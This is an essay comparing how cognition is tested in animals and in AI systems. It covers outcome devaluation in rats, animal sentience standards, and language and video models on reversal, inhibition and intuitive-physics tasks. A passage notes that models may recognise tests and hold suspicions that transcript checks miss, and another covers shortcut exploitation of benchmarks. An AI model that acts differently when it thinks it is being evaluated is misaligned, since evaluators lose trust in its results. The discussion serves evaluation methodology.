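In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to work for a food, and the experimenter then makes that food less attractive. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early example from 1981, in which Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then used an injection to make the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that had received the pellets and the illness at separate times.

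No pellets arrived during this test. If they had, the rats might have stopped pressing only because pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food.

Rats do not always stop working for a reward they have learned to dislike. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an earlier experiment by Adams in which rats kept pressing a lever at the normal rate after the pellets had made them ill. The rats pressed less once pellets began to arrive again, so they had learned to dislike the pellets. Nelson explains that training had turned the lever press into a habit. In Nelson's own experiments, habits developed as the rats settled into steady rates of pressing. A change in the size or schedule of the reward could make well-trained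 rats sensitive to its value again.

The same rat's lever press can therefore meet the desire criterion early in training and fail it later. Similarly, a person who enters a dark room may flick the switch even though they know the light is broken. Failing either test is evidence about that action at that stage of practice, not about whether the species has beliefs and desires.

Another explanation for reduced pressing is that the animal is less hungry or generally unwell. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a control for this. Before each test, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or another flavour of the same drink. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just drunk the earned flavour. Since they had drunk similar amounts of both, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

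### When the rat has to taste the food again

Devaluation can also affect one action and leave another unchanged. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with the order reversed for half of them. In a single session, this sequence earned sugar water. Immediately after that session, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, a delay that had prevented devaluation in earlier experiments with this procedure.

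During the session, both groups performed the final action at about the same rate, 6.9 times a minute in the first group and 6.5 in the second. In a test without reward the next day, the rats that had immediately become ill performed it much less than the others (F(1, 14) = 11.9, which gives p ≈ 0.004). The groups did not differ detectably in how often they performed the first action.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session. Half then tasted the sugar water again, while the rest had plain water. Tasting the sugar water reduced the first action but had no further effect on the final one. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the final action, next to the reward, depends on classical conditioning, which registers the loss of value directly. In their view, the first action depends on the rat's experience of the drink, so it changes only after the rat tastes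 it again and finds it unpleasant.

Robert Rescorla's rats worked less for a devalued food without tasting it again, which seemed to conflict with experiments in which rats needed another taste. In many of those experiments, rats had to push a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever. Rescorla's rats did not, so their lever press came immediately before the reward. This difference may explain the conflict, and Balleine and colleagues' result fits that explanation.

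When an animal performs an action near the food less often, this is weak evidence of desire, because conditioning can also cause the drop. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports that rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to a change in the reward's value but seemed less sensitive to whether their action produced the reward. Rats given saline responded to both changes. A researcher should therefore attribute an action to a belief and a desire only if that same action is sensitive to both the reward's value and whether the action produces it.

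Passing both tests does not make a process cognitive in Buckner's sense. Psychologists usually say that a rat that passes has learned an association between an action and its outcome, and such an association could also explain success in the test that Papineau and Heyes proposed for quail. A process that is cognitive in Buckner's sense need not pass both tests either, because none of his eight indicators requires an action to change when its outcome loses value. The scrub jays that learned how quickly crickets decay come close to meeting the desire criterion, since they changed where they searched before finding any decayed crickets in those stores. But the experiment did not test whether they understood what searching does.

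### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this whole approach. As Heyes and Dickinson summarise their argument, no experiment can test a claim about one belief by itself, because a researcher can always explain a failed prediction by changing some other assumption. Allen and Bekoff also thought the criteria gave too little weight to how a species evolved and how it lives.

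Heyes and Dickinson accept that their tests are not decisive. For example, hungry rats that are made thirsty work harder for sugar water only if they have drunk it while thirsty before. A researcher who saw no change in the rats' behaviour might conclude that it was not intentional, but the rats might not have known how good sugar water would taste when they were thirsty.

Allen and Bekoff's more specific objection is that the chicks still reached the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had always come before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. When the pigeon eventually stopped pecking, the food came back, which made it start pecking again. It went through this full cycle twice in 40 trials.

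The pigeon got food only when it held back from pecking, and getting food revived the pecking. Conditioned attraction to the signal predicts this cycle, but a belief that pecking brings food does not. Occasional success would sustain such a belief only if food sometimes followed a peck. This argument against such a belief is strong for the pigeon but weaker for the chicks, which sometimes did get food at the end of an approach.

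Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that a mental state could be about something without producing a rational action. A bee might have a mental map, for example, even if the behaviour the map influences fails both tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell such a state from one that isn't about anything. Evolution can make an automatic response look sensible in an animal's natural surroundings, so they wanted to see what happens when the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds.

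This justifies demanding an unusual test before accepting a belief about an action, but it doesn't justify treating failure as evidence that the animal has no beliefs at all. The chick that learned to use the shiny tape seems to have recorded something about where the cup would be, even though it couldn't control its approach to the cup. In 2020 the philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen proposed four broader criteria for belief, the first of which is the flexible use of information about the world. According to Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*, they found such flexible behaviour in rats, chimpanzees and dogs.

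### Unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness

Beliefs and desires, as these tests define them, need not be conscious. To draw conclusions about experience, researchers need a premise linking it to something observable. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) propose unlimited associative learning, the open-ended capacity Halina discussed in rooks, as this link. By minimal consciousness they mean basic experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain, without reflection on them.

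They take their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed the properties of a minimal living system and then looked for one capacity that could mark the transition to life. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on a practically endless range of variations. A system with this ability also needs a metabolism to maintain its store of information and a membrane to enclose it, so finding unlimited heredity is evidence of the other properties.

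Bronfman and colleagues make a parallel argument.

1. From a survey of research on consciousness, they list seven features that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness.
2. They argue that the system behind unlimited associative learning must have all seven.
3. They conclude that an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is minimally conscious.

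The seven features are:

- goals and values that change with the animal's internal state
- the binding of separate features into one perceived whole
- the sharing of information among otherwise separate processes
- mental states that last for some time
- selection among actions and objects of attention
- states that represent the body and the world
- a representation of the animal's own body as distinct from its surroundings

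An animal that learns about a combination of colour, shape and smell as a whole must bind these features together. Several such abilities overlap with other tests. Binding can involve combining the senses, which is one of Buckner's indicators, and a rat that stops working for a devalued food shows that the value it places on something can change. On this theory, these abilities first evolved together in the Cambrian period, more than 485 million years ago, and arose separately in three major groups of animals.

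The proposal reverses the role that association plays under Standard Practice, because it treats a sufficiently powerful form of associative learning as evidence of a richer mental life. If Guillem the rook solved the trap tubes by unlimited associative learning rather than causal reasoning, his success would be less impressive as reasoning, but it would be more likely that he has experiences.

### Objections to the marker

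The argument depends on the list of seven features being sufficient for experience. Bronfman and colleagues describe the list as a broad consensus, but agreement that conscious animals have these features doesn't show that anything with all seven must be conscious. Some of the features can also take very simple forms. A single extra unit can explain negative patterning in honeybees, for example, and few people would see that unit as a sign of consciousness. Bronfman and colleagues require the whole set, so critics have to consider the features together, but the argument still needs a reason to think the whole set is sufficient for experience.

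Another objection is that people can do a lot without awareness. Nelson quotes a man who meant to get his car out, but stopped on the way to the garage to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. His movements were well organised, although he was not attending to what he was doing. Defenders of the marker can reply that he was using old habits, whereas their claim is about learning. A better counterexample is the adults who learned to choose B over D without noticing that the items formed a series, because they learned something new. Still, they saw the items and knew they were choosing between them, so the experiment shows that people can learn without being aware of a pattern, but not that they can learn without any conscious experience.

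Researchers could test the marker directly by presenting people with new combinations of stimuli too briefly or faintly to notice, then checking whether they could still learn about the combinations, connect them with later events and build further learning on them. If people could do all of this without awareness, the marker would fail in the one species that can describe its experiences. Otherwise, it would have good support in humans.

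Even then, the marker might fail in other species. In people, tears often accompany strong feelings, but sea turtles shed them to get rid of salt. Unlimited associative learning might likewise require consciousness in humans but not in octopuses or insects. The marker could also miss consciousness in an animal that feels pain but has a very limited ability to learn. Researchers can reduce the risk of false positives by checking whether several unrelated markers agree, but they have no independent way to confirm that an octopus is conscious.

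### Standards of evidence for animal welfare

Uncertainty about consciousness matters more when animals may be suffering. Suppose protecting crabs from a possibly painful method of slaughter would impose a burden of 1 unit, and leaving them unprotected would do 20 units of harm if they can feel pain. Protection is then worthwhile if the probability that they feel pain is above 1 in 20. A scientist could therefore support protection while thinking that crabs probably don't feel pain.

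The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) that the law should protect a whole order of animals if good experiments find statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species in that order. An order is a fairly large group, such as the one containing crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Meeting this standard does not make sentience more likely than not.

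The neuroscientist Michael Woodruff replied that one indicator is too weak a basis for protection. If researchers run ten independent tests on animals that have none of the indicators, using the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Even an indicator that is really present may be weak evidence of sentience, just as fast learning alone is weak evidence of cognition.

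The biologist Culum Brown objected that the standard can also be too strong. Many groups of animals have never been tested, so they cannot meet a standard that requires a positive experiment. Even when animals are tested, small studies often fail to detect a real indicator. Mizuno and colleagues estimated that research on animal cognition has an average statistical power of 17%. At that power, five independent studies of a real indicator would all miss it 39% of the time.

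Both objections can be right, because they concern different errors. Requiring replication would reduce the false positives that make a single indicator too weak. Considering evidence from related animals would help groups that nobody has studied. A review that Birch led for the British government in 2021 used eight criteria instead of one, including whether animals learn by association to avoid harmful stimuli. The following year, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act recognised octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient.

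The debate has since turned to what researchers should assume before they have evidence. In 2024 the philosopher Kristin Andrews argued that they should start from the hypothesis that all animals are conscious, because markers cannot establish which animals are not. In *Evaluating animal consciousness* (2025), Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo still defended gathering evidence from markers, by identifying features that accompany conscious experience in people and looking for similar features in other animals. The two positions are compatible if the presence of a marker can raise the probability that an animal is conscious but its absence does little to lower that probability. Halina's objection to treating association as the null hypothesis also applies to Andrews's starting point, because the claim that every sponge and worm is conscious needs evidence as much as its denial does.

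## Applying the tests to artificial systems

Buckner writes that his theory of cognition needs nothing "magic about brains beyond their workings", and that artificial agents could qualify as cognitive if their representations were "flexible in all the right ways". He warns that building such agents may be harder than it sounds. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues more generally that cognition can emerge in systems with very different structures, and recommends using the methods of comparative psychology to study it in computers.

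The Animal-AI Testbed, an early project that appeared in 2019, put software agents in a simulated arena where they had to find food by going round barriers or keeping track of hidden objects. In 2022 researchers gave some of the same tasks to children aged six to ten. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did better at detours and hidden objects. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which learn to predict text, and to video models, which learn to predict missing parts of a video. These systems learn from general material, so a psychological test can present a problem their developers never trained them to solve.

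### The system under test and the meaning of learning

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, but its answers also depend on its context, the text that the user and the model have produced so far in the session.

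"Learning" can therefore mean changing a model's weights or adjusting to the context without changing them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) isolates the first kind. After an initial phase of training, each copy of a model kept only its weights, so it could not use a record of earlier trials. The experimenters then trained the copies on a new task with new answer symbols. In separate runs, they rewarded the sequence of answers that had been rewarded before, its reverse, or one of two others. Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers in the first phase learned differently from copies whose rewards had not. However, every copy had also practised the reversed sequence in a separate task, so learning it quickly would not be clear evidence of overcoming a habit.

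Most of the experiments below test adjustment within a session, which makes Buckner's indicator of speed hard to apply. A model may learn a new rule after one example, but only after training on more text than a person could read in a lifetime. It can also use an exact record of every earlier trial, whereas a grackle has to remember which container was empty.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the system being tested. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, tools and a record of what it has done. Changing the harness can change the result as much as changing the model, so a score measures the two together.

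### Context sensitivity in a reversal task

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models a task that tests sensitivity to a hidden context. On each trial, the subject saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25 and a wrong one earned nothing. Each word had one correct answer in one context and the opposite answer in the other, and the context changed without warning.

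After a change, a subject that learns each word separately will make a mistake on every word, while a subject that has grasped the structure can make one mistake, conclude that the context has changed, and answer the other three words correctly. This task resembles the test with a buzzer and two chambers, because feedback about one cue has to change the response to another.

Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first mistake was reliably above chance. In those sessions, people were right on that trial more than 90% of the time and the models about 80%, but high scores were guaranteed because the researchers had selected the sessions by performance on the same trial. Only 16.2% of sessions with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, met the standard. Across all the open-weight models' sessions, accuracy on that trial was 45%,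 slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models met the standard more often, as did commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though still less often than people.

The researchers then trained the open-weight models on other sequences from the same kind of task, varying the words and the order of trials. The share of sessions with inference rose to 76.1%, and average accuracy on the critical trial to 77%. Harlow's monkeys similarly formed learning sets, and the same question arises about what carried over. With four words and two recurring contexts, a model could learn that a failure on "baf" should change how it responds to "zir" without representing a context that covers both. Introducing a fifth word in only one context, and testing it just after a change, would help rule this out.

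### Inhibition in language models

Han, Song and colleagues adapted the A-not-B task for language models in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024). They showed a model a series of solved two-option questions, with the options arranged so that the answer was always A, and then asked it a new question whose correct answer was B. In the comparison condition, the earlier answers were not always A.

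The most striking result came from a small model, Llama3-8b, whose accuracy after 25 arithmetic examples was 36% in the comparison condition and 6% when all the earlier answers had been A. Han and colleagues report this as an 83.3% drop, measured relative to the comparison score. But 36% is already below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the model could not solve these problems even without the misleading pattern. It had no correct answer for the pattern to override, and 25 A's in a row gave it a reasonable basis for guessing A.

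The same model's drop in accuracy on common-sense questions, from 92% to 62%, is better evidence of an inhibition problem, because the pattern overrode answers the model could otherwise give. The larger Llama3-70b fell only from 92% to 90%, while Qwen1.5-7b improved on arithmetic, from 86% to 92%. These models are now old, and even in 2024 the error was far from universal.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In one of these, the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word printed in another colour and has to name the ink colour. In the text version, a label replaced the ink. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of conflict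 trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

The difference between models and people was much smaller on a go/no-go task, which requires a response to one colour and none to another. Models responded on 25.4% of the trials where they should have held back, and people on 21.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. As in animals, failing one test of inhibition does not imply failing another. The wording of the test may matter too. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that both of its models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, got every item right on the paper's version of the Stroop task.

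Models can also have trouble setting aside outdated information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to a set of values and asked only for the latest values. As the number of updates grew, accuracy declined towards zero, and the wrong answers were usually values that later updates had replaced. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. People learning pairs of items typically show the opposite pattern, which suggests that models and people fail for different reasons.

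### When an agent's tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents stop using tools that no longer work. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. The tools' names and descriptions did not indicate which group was reliable, so the agent had to learn this from successes and failures, much as a grackle does with two coloured containers.

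When the reliable tool group changed to one that had never worked before, only 25% of GPT-5.5's relevant tool calls went to the new group. This low score reflected a habit of trying several tools at once more than a failure to give up an old one. GPT-5.5 usually called the reliable group along with others, so it still completed the task on 87% of turns. Even on branches where the reliable group stayed the same, only about half of its calls went to that group. The experiment would have tested inhibition better if it had penalized each wasted call.

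Ye also added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score in the table is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so an agent must do well after every change to score highly.

| Model | Score with standard instructions | Score with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
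| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 could switch when it had a reason to, but the instruction states the rule that an animal in a reversal experiment has to discover. The improvement is evidence that the agent can apply the rule, but little evidence about whether it could have found the rule unaided.

### Violation of expectation in video models

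Video models suit the violation-of-expectation method because researchers can measure prediction error directly instead of inferring it from looking time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta. Its encoder turns video into an internal representation, and its predictor estimates the representation of parts that the encoder has not seen. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video produced more prediction error.

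V-JEPA was correct on 98% of video pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks, which is a good control for superficial differences between the videos. Untrained networks scored about 51% on object permanence in IntPhys, but 58% on support in GRASP, so a few of the videos did contain such differences. Trained versions of V-JEPA scored about 86% and 98% on these two properties, but did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions.

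These scores show the models' best performance, because the researchers chose the length of video context that gave each model its highest score on each property. *LikePhys* (2025) offers another way to measure expectation in models that generate video, by checking whether the model assigns a higher likelihood to the possible version of a scene.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and then either continues straight or changes direction. Continuing straight is possible only if the path is clear, and changing direction is possible only if the brick is there. A model that simply reacts more to one kind of movement will therefore be right half the time. This deals with a problem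 in the infant experiments, where a hovering ball is impossible but also looks different from a supported one.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% |

Even the scores just above 50% may be inflated. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. With 506 pairs of videos, the score of a model that guessed would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the best of 12 would average 53.6%, which is almost exactly V-JEPA's score. V-JEPA 2 did somewhat better, and it scored 56.4% on a separate set of videos on which it was tested only once. The human score also has an advantage, because it comes from a majority vote among three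 people.

Training on more varied data has brought only modest gains on some of these tests. *Time-JEPA* (2026) combined video with physical measurements over time and scored 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 points more than a matched model trained on video alone. Using average prediction error as the measure may be part of the difficulty. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted V-JEPA's error frame by frame and found similar curves for possible and impossible videos, so a small amount of noise could determine which had the higher average.

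As with the rooks, prediction error alone is compatible with a simple associative process. V-JEPA is trained to reduce this error, so at least some unusual videos should increase it. A more informative test is whether the model's prediction includes an object that has gone out of sight.

### How a pass can mislead

A language model, unlike a laboratory animal, may have encountered the test in its training data, along with the correct answer and an explanation of what the test measures. Bordes and colleagues guard against this by releasing 344 of their videos without the answers. Zeng and Wang used invented words, so the models could not have memorised the right response to "baf". But psychologists have published many descriptions of reversal learning, and invented words do not hide the structure of the task.

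A model may also find a shortcut that the researchers overlooked. *Logical subspace in LLMs* describes an early version of a deduction test in which every false statement mentioned a category that was missing from the premises. A rule that answered "true" whenever the queried word had appeared got all 800 items right without any deduction. Voudouris and colleagues compare such cases to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Their AI example is image-recognition networks that identify objects very accurately but can fail after changes that people cannot see, which suggests that the networks rely on textures and other superficial features.

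Imitation is a further problem because language models learn from what people have written, including descriptions of how they think. A model can therefore produce a fluent account of noticing a mistake and changing its mind, whether or not any such process produced its answer. Imitated choices can also mislead. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a test in which Centaur made its own choices between two options and the rewards were reversed at trial 50. On average it moved only weakly towards the newly rewarded option, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. A model that only repeats earlier choices can also predict human behaviour in this task reasonably well, because people usually repeat their choices. Good prediction therefore does not show that a model adapts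 as people do.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it identifies a hidden change of rule as a version of a well-known card-sorting task, it can use what it has read about the right strategy. Ye tried to prevent this with neutral descriptions and everyday scheduling requests, and checked the transcripts for signs that agents suspected an evaluation. Such checks can find suspicions that a model writes down, but may miss those it doesn't.

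To address all these problems, researchers can change what a shortcut depends on while still testing the same ability. They can invent new stimuli, reverse the correct answers, put the task in an unfamiliar setting, and measure how well simple rules such as "choose the word that appeared" score. They can also examine errors. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, subjects had to say whether each letter matched the one two positions earlier. Both people and models made more mistakes on letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong position. But the models also wrongly reported a match on 32.8% of ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people, so the shared effect is poor evidence that people and models use the same process.

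### How a failure can mislead

Early tests of dogs suggested that they could not keep track of an object hidden inside a moving container. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the container distracted the dogs, and that later tests with other methods gave better results. They see a parallel in how language models do arithmetic. A model may receive "100" as a single token and a longer number as an arbitrary series of tokens, which makes addition harder. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' performance improved greatly.

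The training objective can cause other odd failures. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Testing only one of these lengths would have led a researcher to underestimate or overestimate how well GPT-4 could count.

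Tests that require answers in words may underestimate what a model can do. *BabyVision* (2026), which compares models with young children on visual problems, therefore includes a version in which models respond with an image. Hou and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71, and the models' stated confidence scored 0.57. But the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did about as well as people's reports, so the models' output contained information about likely errors that they did not put into words.

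Tests designed for people can also set the wrong standard. Ku and colleagues note that both people and language models are more likely to accept a logical argument when they agree with its conclusion. Counting this bias as proof that a model cannot reason, while excusing it in people, would be the error Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

Matched conditions reduce these problems, though they are hard to achieve. In Hou and colleagues' tests, models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time and people 33%. The models could still see the list, so the result doesn't measure their memory capacity. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. People and models played the same strategic games against the same computer opponents, with the same rewards and number of rounds. Models have biases about the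 words "rock", "paper" and "scissors", so the researchers replaced those words with the letters J, Q and Z.

Sohail and colleagues then compared several explanations of the choices, including a reinforcement-learning model that tracks only which actions earn rewards and another that also represents how the opponent will react to the player's choices. This is a formal comparison of an associative explanation with a cognitive one. In a game between an employee and an inspector, GPT-5 earned about as many points as people did. GPT-4.1 earned fewer, an average of 18.5, but rose to 27.8 when prompted to predict the opponent's move first. The study's 2,099 artificial participants were repeated runs of a few models, so they provide little evidence about models in general, just as repeated tests of seven rooks from one colony provide little evidence about rooks in general.

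### What researchers can learn from inside a model

Behaviour leaves many explanations open, but these can be easier to test in artificial systems than in animals. If the weights are available, researchers can record every internal state during a test, change one of those states, and run the same trial again.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested what V-JEPA 2 retains about a hidden object. The researchers made pairs of simple videos that were identical except inside a hidden region, where a ball was either still moving or had vanished. The model's predictor filled in the region, and the researchers checked which version its prediction resembled more. At the moment the ball disappeared from view, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them.

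The same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys, so it could do well on the benchmark without keeping the moving ball in its prediction. Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor on scenes in which a ball entered a box that later opened. After this training, it predicted the ball's presence in 100% of scenes, up from 5%, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training without any boxes also improved the benchmark score, so someone who had seen only the scores might have credited both versions with the same new expectation.

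A weak trace of the ball did survive in the prediction, and one version of the model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers hid most of the surrounding picture too. The encoder also represented the ball's presence perfectly when given the full scene. The failure was in how the predictor used the information available to it. Looking times in chicks or rooks cannot distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to encode the object.

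Zeng and Wang tested whether their language models represented the hidden context internally. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two contexts using the model's internal states while it responded to one pair of words, then tested the classifier on the other pair. It was right 85.0% of the time in sessions with inference and 75.4% in sessions without. The rule-based explanation predicts a context representation that works across words, whereas a model that stored each combination separately would not need one.

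The researchers also trained models to make the internal difference between the two contexts more consistent across situations, without training them to predict the sequence of trials. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. The training had a large effect when applied to the network's middle or higher layers, but little effect when applied to its lower layers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training used labels that identified the hidden context, which also gave the network information about which distinction mattered. Imposing the same regularity on an arbitrary grouping of trials would show whether the improvement came from the shape of the representation or the extra information.

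Internal measurements could test a form of inhibition that does not show in behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters ask a model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The written sentence should be the same in both cases. The experimenters then measure how strongly the model's internal activity resembles its usual representation of that word.

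### Whether these representations are cognitive

Some critics argue that language models are little more than elaborate look-up tables, which match an input to stored text and choose a likely continuation. If so, success on these tests would not involve representations of the kind that Buckner requires. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies that look-up cannot explain everything these models do. He offers four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

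- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The first condition is easy to meet, because almost any state of a network carries some information about its input. If two contexts are equally likely, finding out which one is present removes 1 bit of uncertainty. A readout that is right 85% of the time, with errors equally common in each context, removes 0.39 bits. But a state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the printing works but represents the streets, not the ink, for someone who uses it to navigate.

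Zeng and Wang's experiment is relevant to all four conditions. The trained models' internal states carried information about the context, the models responded correctly to words they had not seen since the change, and altering the states altered their behaviour. There is therefore a good case for calling these states representations. Zeng and Wang also took their measures from research on the human hippocampus, which is part of Buckner's first candidate for the mechanism of cognition.

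More is needed to call the states cognitive. Yetman leaves open whether they amount to beliefs or concepts, and the single extra unit that lets a simple network solve negative patterning would probably meet his conditions. Similar geometry in a hippocampus and a language model could also come from different mechanisms, especially as the model can access every earlier trial. In Zeng and Wang's models, the context could be decoded with about 90% accuracy before each new word appeared, even in sessions without inference, so the models often failed to use information they had.

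Buckner's argument also requires the indicators to occur together because of a shared mechanism. Hou and colleagues found that models' scores on their 13 tasks varied along two main dimensions, the first of which was closely related to model size. Grouping the tasks by the ability they were meant to measure, such as working memory or cognitive control, predicted scores no better than grouping them at random. The first dimension may not reflect a shared mechanism, because larger models usually learn from more data as well, which could improve many separate abilities at once. A better test would be to disable the context representation in one model and check whether reversal, transfer to new words and the learning of an order all suffer while simple associations survive. Researchers can run a similar test on a rat by temporarily switching off part of its brain, but anyone who has a model's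 weights can repeat the test on an exact copy.

### The gaming problem and theories of consciousness

Evidence that a model's processing is cognitive would not establish that it has experiences, for the same reason as in animals. Behavioural markers of consciousness are also much less reliable for language models than for animals. A language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of what convinces people that a creature is suffering, whereas an injured animal that tends its wound or gives up food to avoid pain did not learn to do so from such descriptions. Companies also train their models to respond in ways people like, and can train them either to claim feelings or to deny them.

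A system that is good at reproducing human behaviour will also reproduce the markers of consciousness, so their presence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the probability that the system is conscious. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem, though it doesn't require any intention to deceive. A denial of consciousness is equally uninformative. The problem is most serious for conversation, but it also affects tests that describe a painful penalty in words and ask the model to choose, because stories and textbooks describe how people make such choices.

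One alternative is to look for the internal processes that scientific theories associate with consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators based on these theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store that makes it available to many specialised processes. A researcher can check for such a store by examining a system's design and internal states, without relying on the system's reports about itself. Other indicators come from theories that emphasise feedback within perception or the monitoring of one's own mental states. Butlin and colleagues concluded that none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

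This approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists reject. The theories also disagree with one another, and their evidence comes mainly from humans, who share many other features. A programmer could give a small program a limited store that shares its contents with several subroutines, but few people would think the program conscious. Supporters of global workspace theory would then have to say what else a workspace needs, and do so before knowing which machines would qualify.
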